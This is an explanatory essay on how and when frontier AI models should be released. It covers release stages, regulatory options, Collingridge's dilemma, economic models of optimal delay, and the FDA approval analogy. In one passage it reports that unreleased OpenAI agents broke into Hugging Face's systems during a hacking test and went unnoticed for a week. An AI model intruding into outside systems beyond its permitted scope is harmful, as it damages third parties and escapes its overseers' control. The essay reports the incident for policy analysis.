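# How to decide which AI systems are introduced, when, and how fast

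## What is being decided, and who decides if nobody else does?

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. A developer runs a very large amount of data through the program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers become useful. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Somebody has to decide whether such a model should exist, who may use it and from what date, and how soon a stronger one may replace it. A public authority reviews medicines before they go on sale. The arrangements for AI are new and differ between countries, and in the United States they depend largely on the companies' voluntary promises.

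Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a trigger for rules because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, and it is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic already has a partial version. Its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan site's account of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei thinks today's models cannot manage the full version, though models of the near future might.

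### From training to wide use

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published accounts of the weeks before its release.

Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the most expensive and time-consuming stage according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the model acquires its basic abilities from data. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well. A developer can stop or postpone either part, or delete the result, and lose only money and time. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January. In the summer, OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest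 planned run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August.

The reason for the summer stop suggests that a developer may not be able to undo everything, even before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skill. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that a model OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named played a key role, that OpenAI has since deactivated it, and that the company did not know about the attack until a week afterwards. Switching the model off was easy but did not undo the break-in.

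Companies usually use a model internally, finished or not, before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal use as access exclusively within the developing organisation, with the system already doing useful work. Employees often get a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request, which may have permission to read the company's code or launch training runs. The developer can withdraw such a model without consulting anyone, but withdrawal doesn't recover a stolen copy of the weights, which is partly why Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Nor does it undo the research the model has already done. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use internal models to automate AI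 research, with limited outside oversight, so even an unreleased model can bring forward the date of the next one. It is hard to say how much this happens. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies organise internal use.

Limited release gives access only to chosen outsiders. Astra reached this step on 3 September, when a limited set of organisations received it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The developer knows who these users are and can cut any of them off, but it cannot take back what they have already made. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and wrote working attacks on them, and code of that kind keeps working after the user's account is closed.

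General release opens a model to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads. For Astra it began almost at once. A day after the limited release, Business customers, and Pro customers paying $100 or $200 a month, were also getting the model (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Developers sometimes plan a staged release, widening access in steps with checks between them, but a single day leaves little time for a check.

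How much a developer can undo after general release depends on where the weights are. Astra is a hosted model, so the weights stay on computers that OpenAI or its partners control, and users send requests to them. OpenAI can add a filter, refuse a class of requests or close the service at any time. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone can copy the file, run it on private machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot change or recall those copies, so publishing weights is the one step in the sequence that it can never reverse. Publishing lets outsiders study the model and use it without depending on the company, but the decision deserves more care than opening a hosted service, even though the two may look the same to a customer.

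Wide use in the economy comes last and has no set date. Firms build a model into their software, reorganise jobs around it and stop training people for the work it does. OpenAI's follow-up model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a step in this direction. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), it produces documents that follow the conventions of law, finance and accounting and fit a client's own templates. Retiring one model is still easy at this stage because customers move to its successor, but retiring the whole kind of system would mean reorganising the offices that depend on it. That burden would fall mostly on people who had no part in the original decision.

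### Four decisions that people run together

Arguments about "releasing AI" often mix up four decisions: whether to introduce a system, to whom, when, and how fast later systems may follow. Astra is an example of how these decisions can be separated.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still decided to release it, because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Ordinary customers would get Astra with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted, and a small group of testers would get those abilities first.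 OpenAI also delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened protections.

None of the judgements about the September model settled how soon the next should come. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, within eleven weeks. The improvement was moderate, from 57 to 62 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but moderate improvements at that interval add up. An authority could examine every model in a series, find each one acceptable, and still oversee a series that moves faster than schools, courts or security teams can adjust. Even a slow series may contain a model that nobody should release.

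### Four kinds of instrument

Anyone who wants to influence these decisions has four kinds of instrument to choose from.

Advice doesn't change who decides. A traveller can read a government travel warning and still board the plane. The same is true of voluntary pledges, since a company faces no penalty for breaking one. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to the text quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

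Requiring permission reverses the default. A builder who needs a permit cannot dig until the council agrees, so if the council does nothing, no house is built. The builder must make the case for building, rather than objectors having to make the case against it.

Other rules limit speed. A fishing quota, for example, lets every licensed boat go out but caps the season's catch so that the stock can recover. The nearest equivalent in AI is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a new model may not do certain work. Anthropic requires itself to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on future models.

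Liability applies after harm occurs. The maker of a faulty heater pays for the house that burns down, and the prospect of paying gives the maker a reason to test heaters. This works without an inspector or a forecast, but it requires a victim who can trace the damage to its source and a defendant rich enough to pay. Liability is therefore much better suited to harms like a house fire than to catastrophes.

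Only a limit on speed directly addresses how quickly one system follows another. Requiring permission may slow the series as a side effect, because reviews take time, but an efficient authority that approves everything would barely slow it.

### The developer decides by default

Where no rule applies, the developer makes all four decisions. By its own account, OpenAI wrote the framework that defines "Critical", ran the evaluations that placed Astra in that category, judged the safeguards sufficient and chose the date. Those judgements may well have been sound.

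American law does little to change this. In *United States*, a lawyer's survey from November 2026, Tam described federal policy as largely voluntary and found that bills requiring audits and pre-release evaluations had not yet become law. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not require them to ask permission before release. The federal government has also begun to intervene without a statute. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that it approves releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*,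 pointed out that the framework behind this was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

Developers decide under competition, which is the main reason to doubt that the default produces good timing. In the weeks after Astra's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on the Artificial Analysis index at a lower launch price. OpenAI's November model came with a 20% cut in the standard price of input and output, but Mynavi News still put it at 62 on the index, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and just ahead of Carbon at 60. With margins this thin, a company notices every week of delay. Amodei called his own six-week postponement "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Precautions also cost money even when work continues. OpenAI estimated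 that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A developer that delays or takes such precautions alone gives its rivals an advantage, while everyone benefits from the added safety.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's proposals for legislation would make the regulator a single point of failure, with nobody to keep the officials honest. He also expects that large developers would end up writing the rules aimed at them and shutting newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reported. These are serious objections to particular ways of taking the decision away from companies, but they don't show that a company in a close race will choose the right moment to introduce a system.

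### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Even a wise and independent decision-maker would face a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still steer a technology, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote both passages in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

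The stages of an AI model's life fit this pattern quite closely. During training, the developer has nearly complete control but knows almost nothing about how the model will affect society. Each later step brings more knowledge and leaves less power to reverse course. Testing provides some early information. OpenAI, for example, learned before release that Astra could break into hardened systems. But tests of ability can't show what millions of users will choose to do with a model, or what will happen to junior accountants. A developer that hosts its model keeps some control, because it can still switch the model off long after release, though doing so becomes more disruptive over time.

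Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma and pass over his remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment early. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure, and frontier AI has developed in nearly the opposite way. Genus and Stirling also note that similar decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody yet has experience with the technology itself. That is a good reason to look at medicines and genetic engineering before deciding about AI. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, is meant to collect such knowledge in time to inform public decisions.

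The pacing problem is the simpler complaint that technology changes faster than law. Either old rules stay in force after the facts have changed, or a new activity has no rules at all. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted a June essay in which Amodei wrote that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". In the same essay, he wrote that early government action was "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He was promoting his company's bill at the time, but the dates support his claim. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. At the interval between the two Astra models, one model could replace another about five times in that gap.

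Rules can also fall behind by failing to cover AI systems that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper found that AI laws and bills had inherited from ordinary product regulation the assumption that duties begin when a product goes on the market. One federal bill they examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would enforce its requirements only once a company released a system externally. A model used only inside the company, for example to help design its successor, would escape enforcement however capable it was.

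The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma often appear together, but they need different solutions. The pacing problem is that law changes too slowly, even when everyone knows what it ought to require. Faster lawmaking would help with that, but not with Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns knowledge and the power to act on it. Legislators who could pass any bill overnight would still not know what to put in it. Postponing a release gives a slow legislature time to catch up and researchers time to run more tests, but it produces very little evidence about effects that appear only when large numbers of people use a system. Getting that evidence requires releasing the system to someone.

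## How fast should a powerful technology be introduced?

Economists and philosophers usually treat timing as a trade-off. Each year of delay means a year without the technology's benefits, but waiting may lower the chance that it causes a disaster. The right delay depends on the size of these two effects, and a short formula describes much of the problem.

### A worked example

This example is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for AI. Suppose people introduce a technology once, on a date they choose, and the whole risk falls on that date. If they wait t years, the expected cost is

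Cost = B·t + p·e^(−kt)·L

Here B is the benefit lost per year of delay, p is the chance of catastrophe if they go ahead today, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. The rate at which waiting cuts the risk is k. When k is 0.5, for instance, the risk shrinks by about 39% a year. The cost is lowest when a little more waiting would cost exactly as much as it saves, which gives

Best delay = (1/k)·ln(k·p·L/B)

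or zero if that is negative (ln is the natural logarithm).

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the loss would equal 200 years of benefits, and k = 0.5, the best delay is about 4.6 years. This delay reduces the risk to 1% and the total expected loss, including the benefits forgone while waiting, from 20 years' worth of benefits to about 6.6. The best delay is zero if the initial risk is only 1%, or if it is 10% but k is 0.05, because a year of waiting then reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by no more than one year's worth of benefits.

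| Initial risk | k | Best delay | Risk when introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | none | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 6.9 years | 5% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.6 years | 1% |
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 years | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.5 | none | 1% |

Delaying a technology helps only if people use the time to learn something or fix something. A pause during which nobody studies the technology loses benefits and makes it almost no safer. The longest delays are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace, slow enough to take years but fast enough to be worth waiting for.

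The best delay grows slowly with the size of the catastrophe. With k at 0.5, each tenfold increase in the loss adds 4.6 years to the best delay. Two people who disagree sharply about how bad a disaster would be may therefore be closer on timing than two people who disagree about whether safety research works. This is a problem because k is probably the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, examines the uncertain productivity of safety work.

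The formula also can never lead to giving a technology up, because it assumes that the losses from delay keep growing forever. If the risk is high and nothing reduces it, the formula's answer is to go ahead at once, when it may be more sensible not to go ahead at all.

### Protective technologies first

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, proposed in 2002 that people should think about the order in which technologies arrive as well as the overall speed. Under this approach, which he called differential technological development, societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. A world that can make vaccines quickly is better prepared when cheap tools for designing viruses appear. In the worked example, this approach means lowering p or L before the dangerous technology arrives, and it doesn't require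 holding back everything else.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner that describes a dangerous period when people can already build doomsday technologies but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster economic growth raises the risk in the near term but shortens this period, so it can improve the odds of surviving in the long run.

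The main objection is that nobody has much control over the order in which technologies arrive. Controlling it requires predicting which technologies will turn out to be protective, which is Collingridge's knowledge problem again. Many technologies are also both protective and dangerous. Astra's ability to find unknown security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it. And research depends more on money and technical difficulty than on anyone's plan. Bostrom himself concedes in the 2026 paper that these two factors largely determine when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks) becomes possible.

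This objection is much stronger against plans to reorder whole fields of science than against small choices about access. A company that decides who gets an account can give software maintainers a hacking-capable model a month before everyone else, which is differential development on a small scale. This works only if the maintainers can fix their systems within that month.

### Learning by waiting

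In the worked example, the technology arrives all at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that spreads through an economy sector by sector, which is closer to how firms take up AI. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. The sectors using it then suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them can't switch back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that in schools, for example, once students use chatbots everywhere, it may be impossible to stop them, even after it becomes clear that they are learning less.

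Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem slightly less likely. If μ is the current estimate of the probability that there will be a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

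A sector should switch when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

αN − O > μλη·[O/(ρ − g) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − G)]

The new and old technologies have qualities N and O and growth rates G and g. The parameter α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it does there after a disaster. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value later output. The left side is the output gained now. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that disaster strikes, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the bracket is everything a stuck sector would lose from then on.

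Early on, the gain is small and the estimated probability of disaster is high, so few sectors pass the test. Sectors with the least potential for damage should adopt the technology first, and adoption should speed up as more years pass without a disaster. The argument depends on irreversibility. If η were zero, the right side would be zero, and every sector should switch once the new technology produced more than the old one, because it could switch back as soon as trouble appeared.

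In the model, when potential damages are large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its misuse becomes more harmful as it improves, and because most of its benefits come in a very productive future, a short delay gives up relatively little. With damages of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of getting stuck, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if the gap is 1.8 points.

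Those figures are too unreliable to use as a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% disaster probability by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they warn that all the inputs are hugely uncertain. The example also assumes that the two technologies are equally good in year zero, so the first adopters would gain nothing. Their formula then implies no adoption for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growth case and nine in the faster one. Part of the long wait therefore comes from the modest starting point rather than from caution. An AI model that is much better than the old method on its first day would pass the test sooner.

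Private firms adopt too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them, and this result depends less on the exact numbers. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so a sector that should wait longest might adopt first. A uniform tax on using the technology would delay every sector but couldn't change that order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on the unregulated outcome by letting low-damage sectors choose when to adopt and banning the technology in high-damage sectors until a set date.

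Other assumptions would weaken or reverse the case for going slowly. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, the sector should eventually use it even after a disaster. In that case, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption. Faster adoption can also be the better policy if regulation can prevent misuse directly. The model also assumes that society learns at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do.

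### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman defend that last assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Their argument is reasonable for harms that testers can look for in advance, such as hacking, but much less convincing for changes in jobs and training, which appear only once a technology is widely used.

Gans (2025), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harms through real use. In that case, faster adoption generally lets people find harms and respond to them sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible. The disagreement between the two approaches is mostly about facts, namely where the evidence on a particular harm comes from and whether users can stop once they have seen it. These may differ by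 harm.

With real technologies, firms learn both by scaling up and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can do either. Scaling up is risky because the firm can't scale back down, while waiting postpones the gains. The firm may know more than the regulator. Its incentives are also skewed, because it captures a large share of the gains if the technology turns out well or escapes part of the harm if it turns out badly.

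Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, using only what it knows, and makes that the maximum, so the cap changes as evidence arrives. If a firm with a strong incentive to hurry holds back, it has probably seen bad news or thinks some might come, so the regulator should let it wait. A firm's eagerness to go faster doesn't show that the news is good, because the firm would be eager even when it shouldn't be.

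Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however its incentives are skewed. When the technology has a finite number of levels, it is also the only such policy that a regulator would still want to follow later if it had not committed to it in advance. A regulator who understood the firm well might do better on average with another policy, such as a tax. The proof also depends on the demanding assumption that the regulator can calculate its own best path.

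An earlier model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) deals with testing and liability rather than a cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo place it among models about learning by doing. Testing produces evidence while the technology is still used on a small scale, and liability covers harms that the tests missed, unless they are too large for the developer to pay for.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

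Benefits and losses are harder to compare when a disaster could kill everyone, because they can no longer be measured in the same units. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) models AI as raising economic growth but bringing a small chance of human extinction, and asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's summary, the answer depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether the wellbeing from consumption has an upper limit.

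The risk of death worth accepting in exchange for wealth from AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of life is worth six times what a person spends in it, and that AI would make everybody fifty times richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, a person should accept a one-off risk of death of up to about 40%. If the value of extra income falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 in the standard formula), the limit is about 14%, and even infinite wealth would barely raise it. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable.

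Coding errors can also change results in this area. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include the option of pausing. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the corrected code, some pause was worthwhile in certain cases.

According to Bostrom's summary, Jones found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. A person who already has plenty of money may not want much more of it, but may still want more years to spend it.

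In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Under these assumptions, launching immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%, so the result depends mostly on the assumption about longevity.

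When waiting makes the launch safer, Bostrom's best delay has the same shape as the formula in the worked example:

Best delay = (1/r)·ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

Here r is the rate of safety progress, m is today's yearly risk of death (1/40), and n is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). Deaths during the wait replace B. The table gives some of his results, with the initial risk across the top and its yearly reduction down the side.

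| Safety progress | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom argues that further adjustments don't overturn the general pattern of modest delays. That is true when safety progress is fast, but not when it is slow. In the table, launching now is best with a 50% risk and 1% progress a year. If people discount future years at a conventional 3% annually, the best delay becomes 29 years, because discounting greatly reduces the value of those extra centuries of life but barely changes how much the danger of dying soon matters.

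The moral assumptions matter at least as much. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, but in 2003 he showed that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be right as long as they lower the risk of extinction. His simple launch-or-never comparison also only adds up years of life, so a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would count as better than never launching if the survivors lived to 1,400. He then uses models that give less weight to additional years and more weight to people who are badly off, although the latter tends to favour an earlier launch.

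On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as an argument for acceleration anyway. Someone replied that the paper deliberately examines one moral viewpoint in isolation, which isn't the viewpoint its defender would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom does read the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper is most useful for showing that delay harms people, but it is a poor guide to how much risk one group of people may impose on everyone else.

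### Jobs and demand

Speed may matter even if no catastrophe is possible. In Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the firms that lose sales cut costs by replacing more workers. New kinds of work pull in the other direction. In simplified form:

Change in labour's share of income = new tasks − (adoption × substitution) − feedback from weak demand

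This gives three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, labour's share of national income holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly, but AI's capabilities grow more slowly than a critical rate, the share falls and then settles at a lower level. Above the critical rate, the feedback drives the share towards zero unless the government intervenes.

Slower deployment reduces the adoption term, so it can help keep an economy out of the worst regime. But in Chen's sensitivity tests, the growth of AI capability and the creation of new tasks mattered most. When capability grew by 5% a year, labour's share declined gradually, much as it has in the past. At 20%, the share fell substantially within a decade, and consumption dropped by 5 to 12%, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Across 2,000 runs with randomly chosen inputs, the median outcome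 was benign, but about 14% of runs produced a fall in demand of more than 30%.

These numbers come from a single-author preprint by Chen, who describes it as "a stress test, not a forecast". Chen acknowledges that a simplifying assumption about how much owners of capital spend makes the downward spiral stronger. The printed proof of the critical rate also appears to contain a sign error, because its formula implies that stronger displacement makes the economy more stable, the opposite of the paper's stated conclusion. The three regimes plausibly describe what could happen, but the model doesn't establish where the boundary lies.

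Adoption in Chen's model follows an S-shaped curve with a fixed ceiling, so slowing it only postpones the same amount of automation. The extra years help if people use them to retrain, create new kinds of work or set up support for those who lose income. In one simulation with 20% capability growth, a large transfer programme that began within six months kept labour's share above 40%.

### What delay costs

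Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually cure most diseases, many people who could have been saved will die for each year it is delayed. Critics of medicine regulators have long made the same complaint about patients who die waiting for a drug. People who argue for caution should count the losses from delay, which are greatest for the old, the sick and the poor, because they have the least time to wait or the most to gain.

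The daily total is still an upper limit, because only deaths that AI would have prevented count. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Delaying a model by a month would lead to few extra deaths if it mainly drafts contracts, but could lead to far more if it designs cures and hospitals are ready to use them.

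Delay can also make the eventual introduction more dangerous. Suppose a government stops the training of new models but lets work on chips and algorithms continue. Developers then accumulate the means to build much stronger models, which researchers call an overhang. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every year, developers could train at eight times the old scale after a three-year pause. Without the pause, people would have encountered models at two and four times the old scale first, with some time to adjust to each. In the terms of the worked example, the pause is worthwhile only if safety work lowers the risk by more than the overhang raises it. A rule that also slowed chips and algorithms, or that let training resume in steps, would leave a smaller jump.

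Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Work could move to less careful developers or countries. An exemption for national security could push AI into the military, and a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. These are possibilities rather than measured effects, and most depend on how a government designs the pause.

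The timing of deployment matters. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest after a dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. Researchers would solve the easiest problems first, and progress would slow after perhaps a year or so. In his models, the best plan is therefore often to move quickly until AGI is available and then pause for months or a few years. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which only works if developers are willing to act on a failure.

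This advice depends on the danger coming mainly at launch, but the break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. If a system can do serious harm while researchers are still examining it, the late pause is itself a risky period, and some of the safety work has to be done before the system exists.

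## Should AI need approval before release, as medicines do?

A failed safety test delays a launch only if somebody acts on the result. For AI, that is usually the developer. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, can keep a medicine off the market until the evidence satisfies the agency. Several lawyers and researchers have proposed the same arrangement for AI models.

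In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator relies on the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Firms run more trials than they otherwise would because the regulator can say no. Drug companies also want to behave well because the same agency will judge their next drug, and new drugs earn more than old ones.

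### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new molecule on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must send the FDA its results and a plan for the trials. The trials may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, so the company needs evidence at this step but not explicit approval.

Human trials come in three phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients, with the largest groups in phase III. The company runs and pays for the trials, while the FDA follows the results and can order changes or stop a trial at any point. Carpenter and Ezell note that these trials account for most of the system's cost, rather than the agency's decision.

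The company then submits its trial results and manufacturing data for review. At this stage, the burden of proof is entirely on the company. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA aims to decide within about ten months, or six for priority drugs. The drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target.

After approval, the burden largely moves to the regulator. The FDA collects reports of side effects and can order new warnings, ask for further trials or remove the drug, but sales continue until it finds a reason to act. Oversight after approval is the weakest step. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of any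 plan to release a model quickly and let the developer finish testing it afterwards.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in thousands of children. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the applicant for more evidence, and the harm came to light before the agency had decided whether to approve it. Some American doctors still received it for experimental use, which the law barely regulated.

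Until 1962, the FDA judged only whether a drug was safe and had at most 180 days to refuse it (Peltzman, 1973, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*). Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on expensive new drugs that barely worked, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide. The resulting law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the 180-day limit, and gave the FDA control over human trials.

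The law was an odd response to the disaster. Its requirement that drugs be proven effective would hardly have helped, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. The Cato Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, argues that the FDA might well have approved thalidomide eventually, and cites two drug researchers who believe the new law wouldn't have kept it off the market either. But the law's control over human trials did address how Americans had been exposed to the drug.

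Kelsey's questions delayed approval of thalidomide until evidence of the deformities emerged from other countries, where patients were already taking it. An AI regulator may not be able to learn from other countries' experience first, because a developer can release a hosted model in most of the world on the same day.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman, an economist, counted the drugs sold each year that contained a chemical formula nobody had marketed before. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To find out whether this would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962. In simplified form,

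New drugs this year = k × (drugs firms want on the market − drugs already there)

The number of new drugs that firms want depends on the volume of prescriptions and on spending on doctors. Peltzman estimated k, the share of the gap that firms close in a year, at about two-thirds. His model projected about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

Having fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for new drugs would have slumped once doctors had tried them. But drugs launched in 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets after one year and still held 8.3% after four. Hospitals, which often bought through expert committees, took up these drugs more slowly than other buyers but bought them about as heavily by the fourth year.

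He then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for the drugs and what they did pay. The missing drugs cost Americans $300 to $400 million of surplus a year. Using a deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, he estimated the savings on useless drugs at $100 to $150 million, then cut that by more than half because doctors soon abandoned such drugs anyway. Weaker price competition cost another $50 million. Overall, he compared the law to a tax of 5 to 10% on everything Americans spent on drugs.

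Peltzman also found little evidence that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. He thought the law kept bad drugs out mostly by reducing the number of new drugs overall, and that an arbitrary quota would have produced much the same data. If he was right, the FDA was failing to select for effective drugs, which is what distinguishes approval from a simple limit on numbers.

After Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's study in Newsweek, FDA officials and their supporters attacked it at Senate hearings, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile of Peltzman. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a formal comment on it in the same economics journal. The FDA and others argued that new drugs had declined because researchers had run out of easy discoveries. Peltzman's own data offer some support for this, since new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just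 before the law passed. He attributes that earlier fall to market conditions, but his model relies on only 15 yearly observations.

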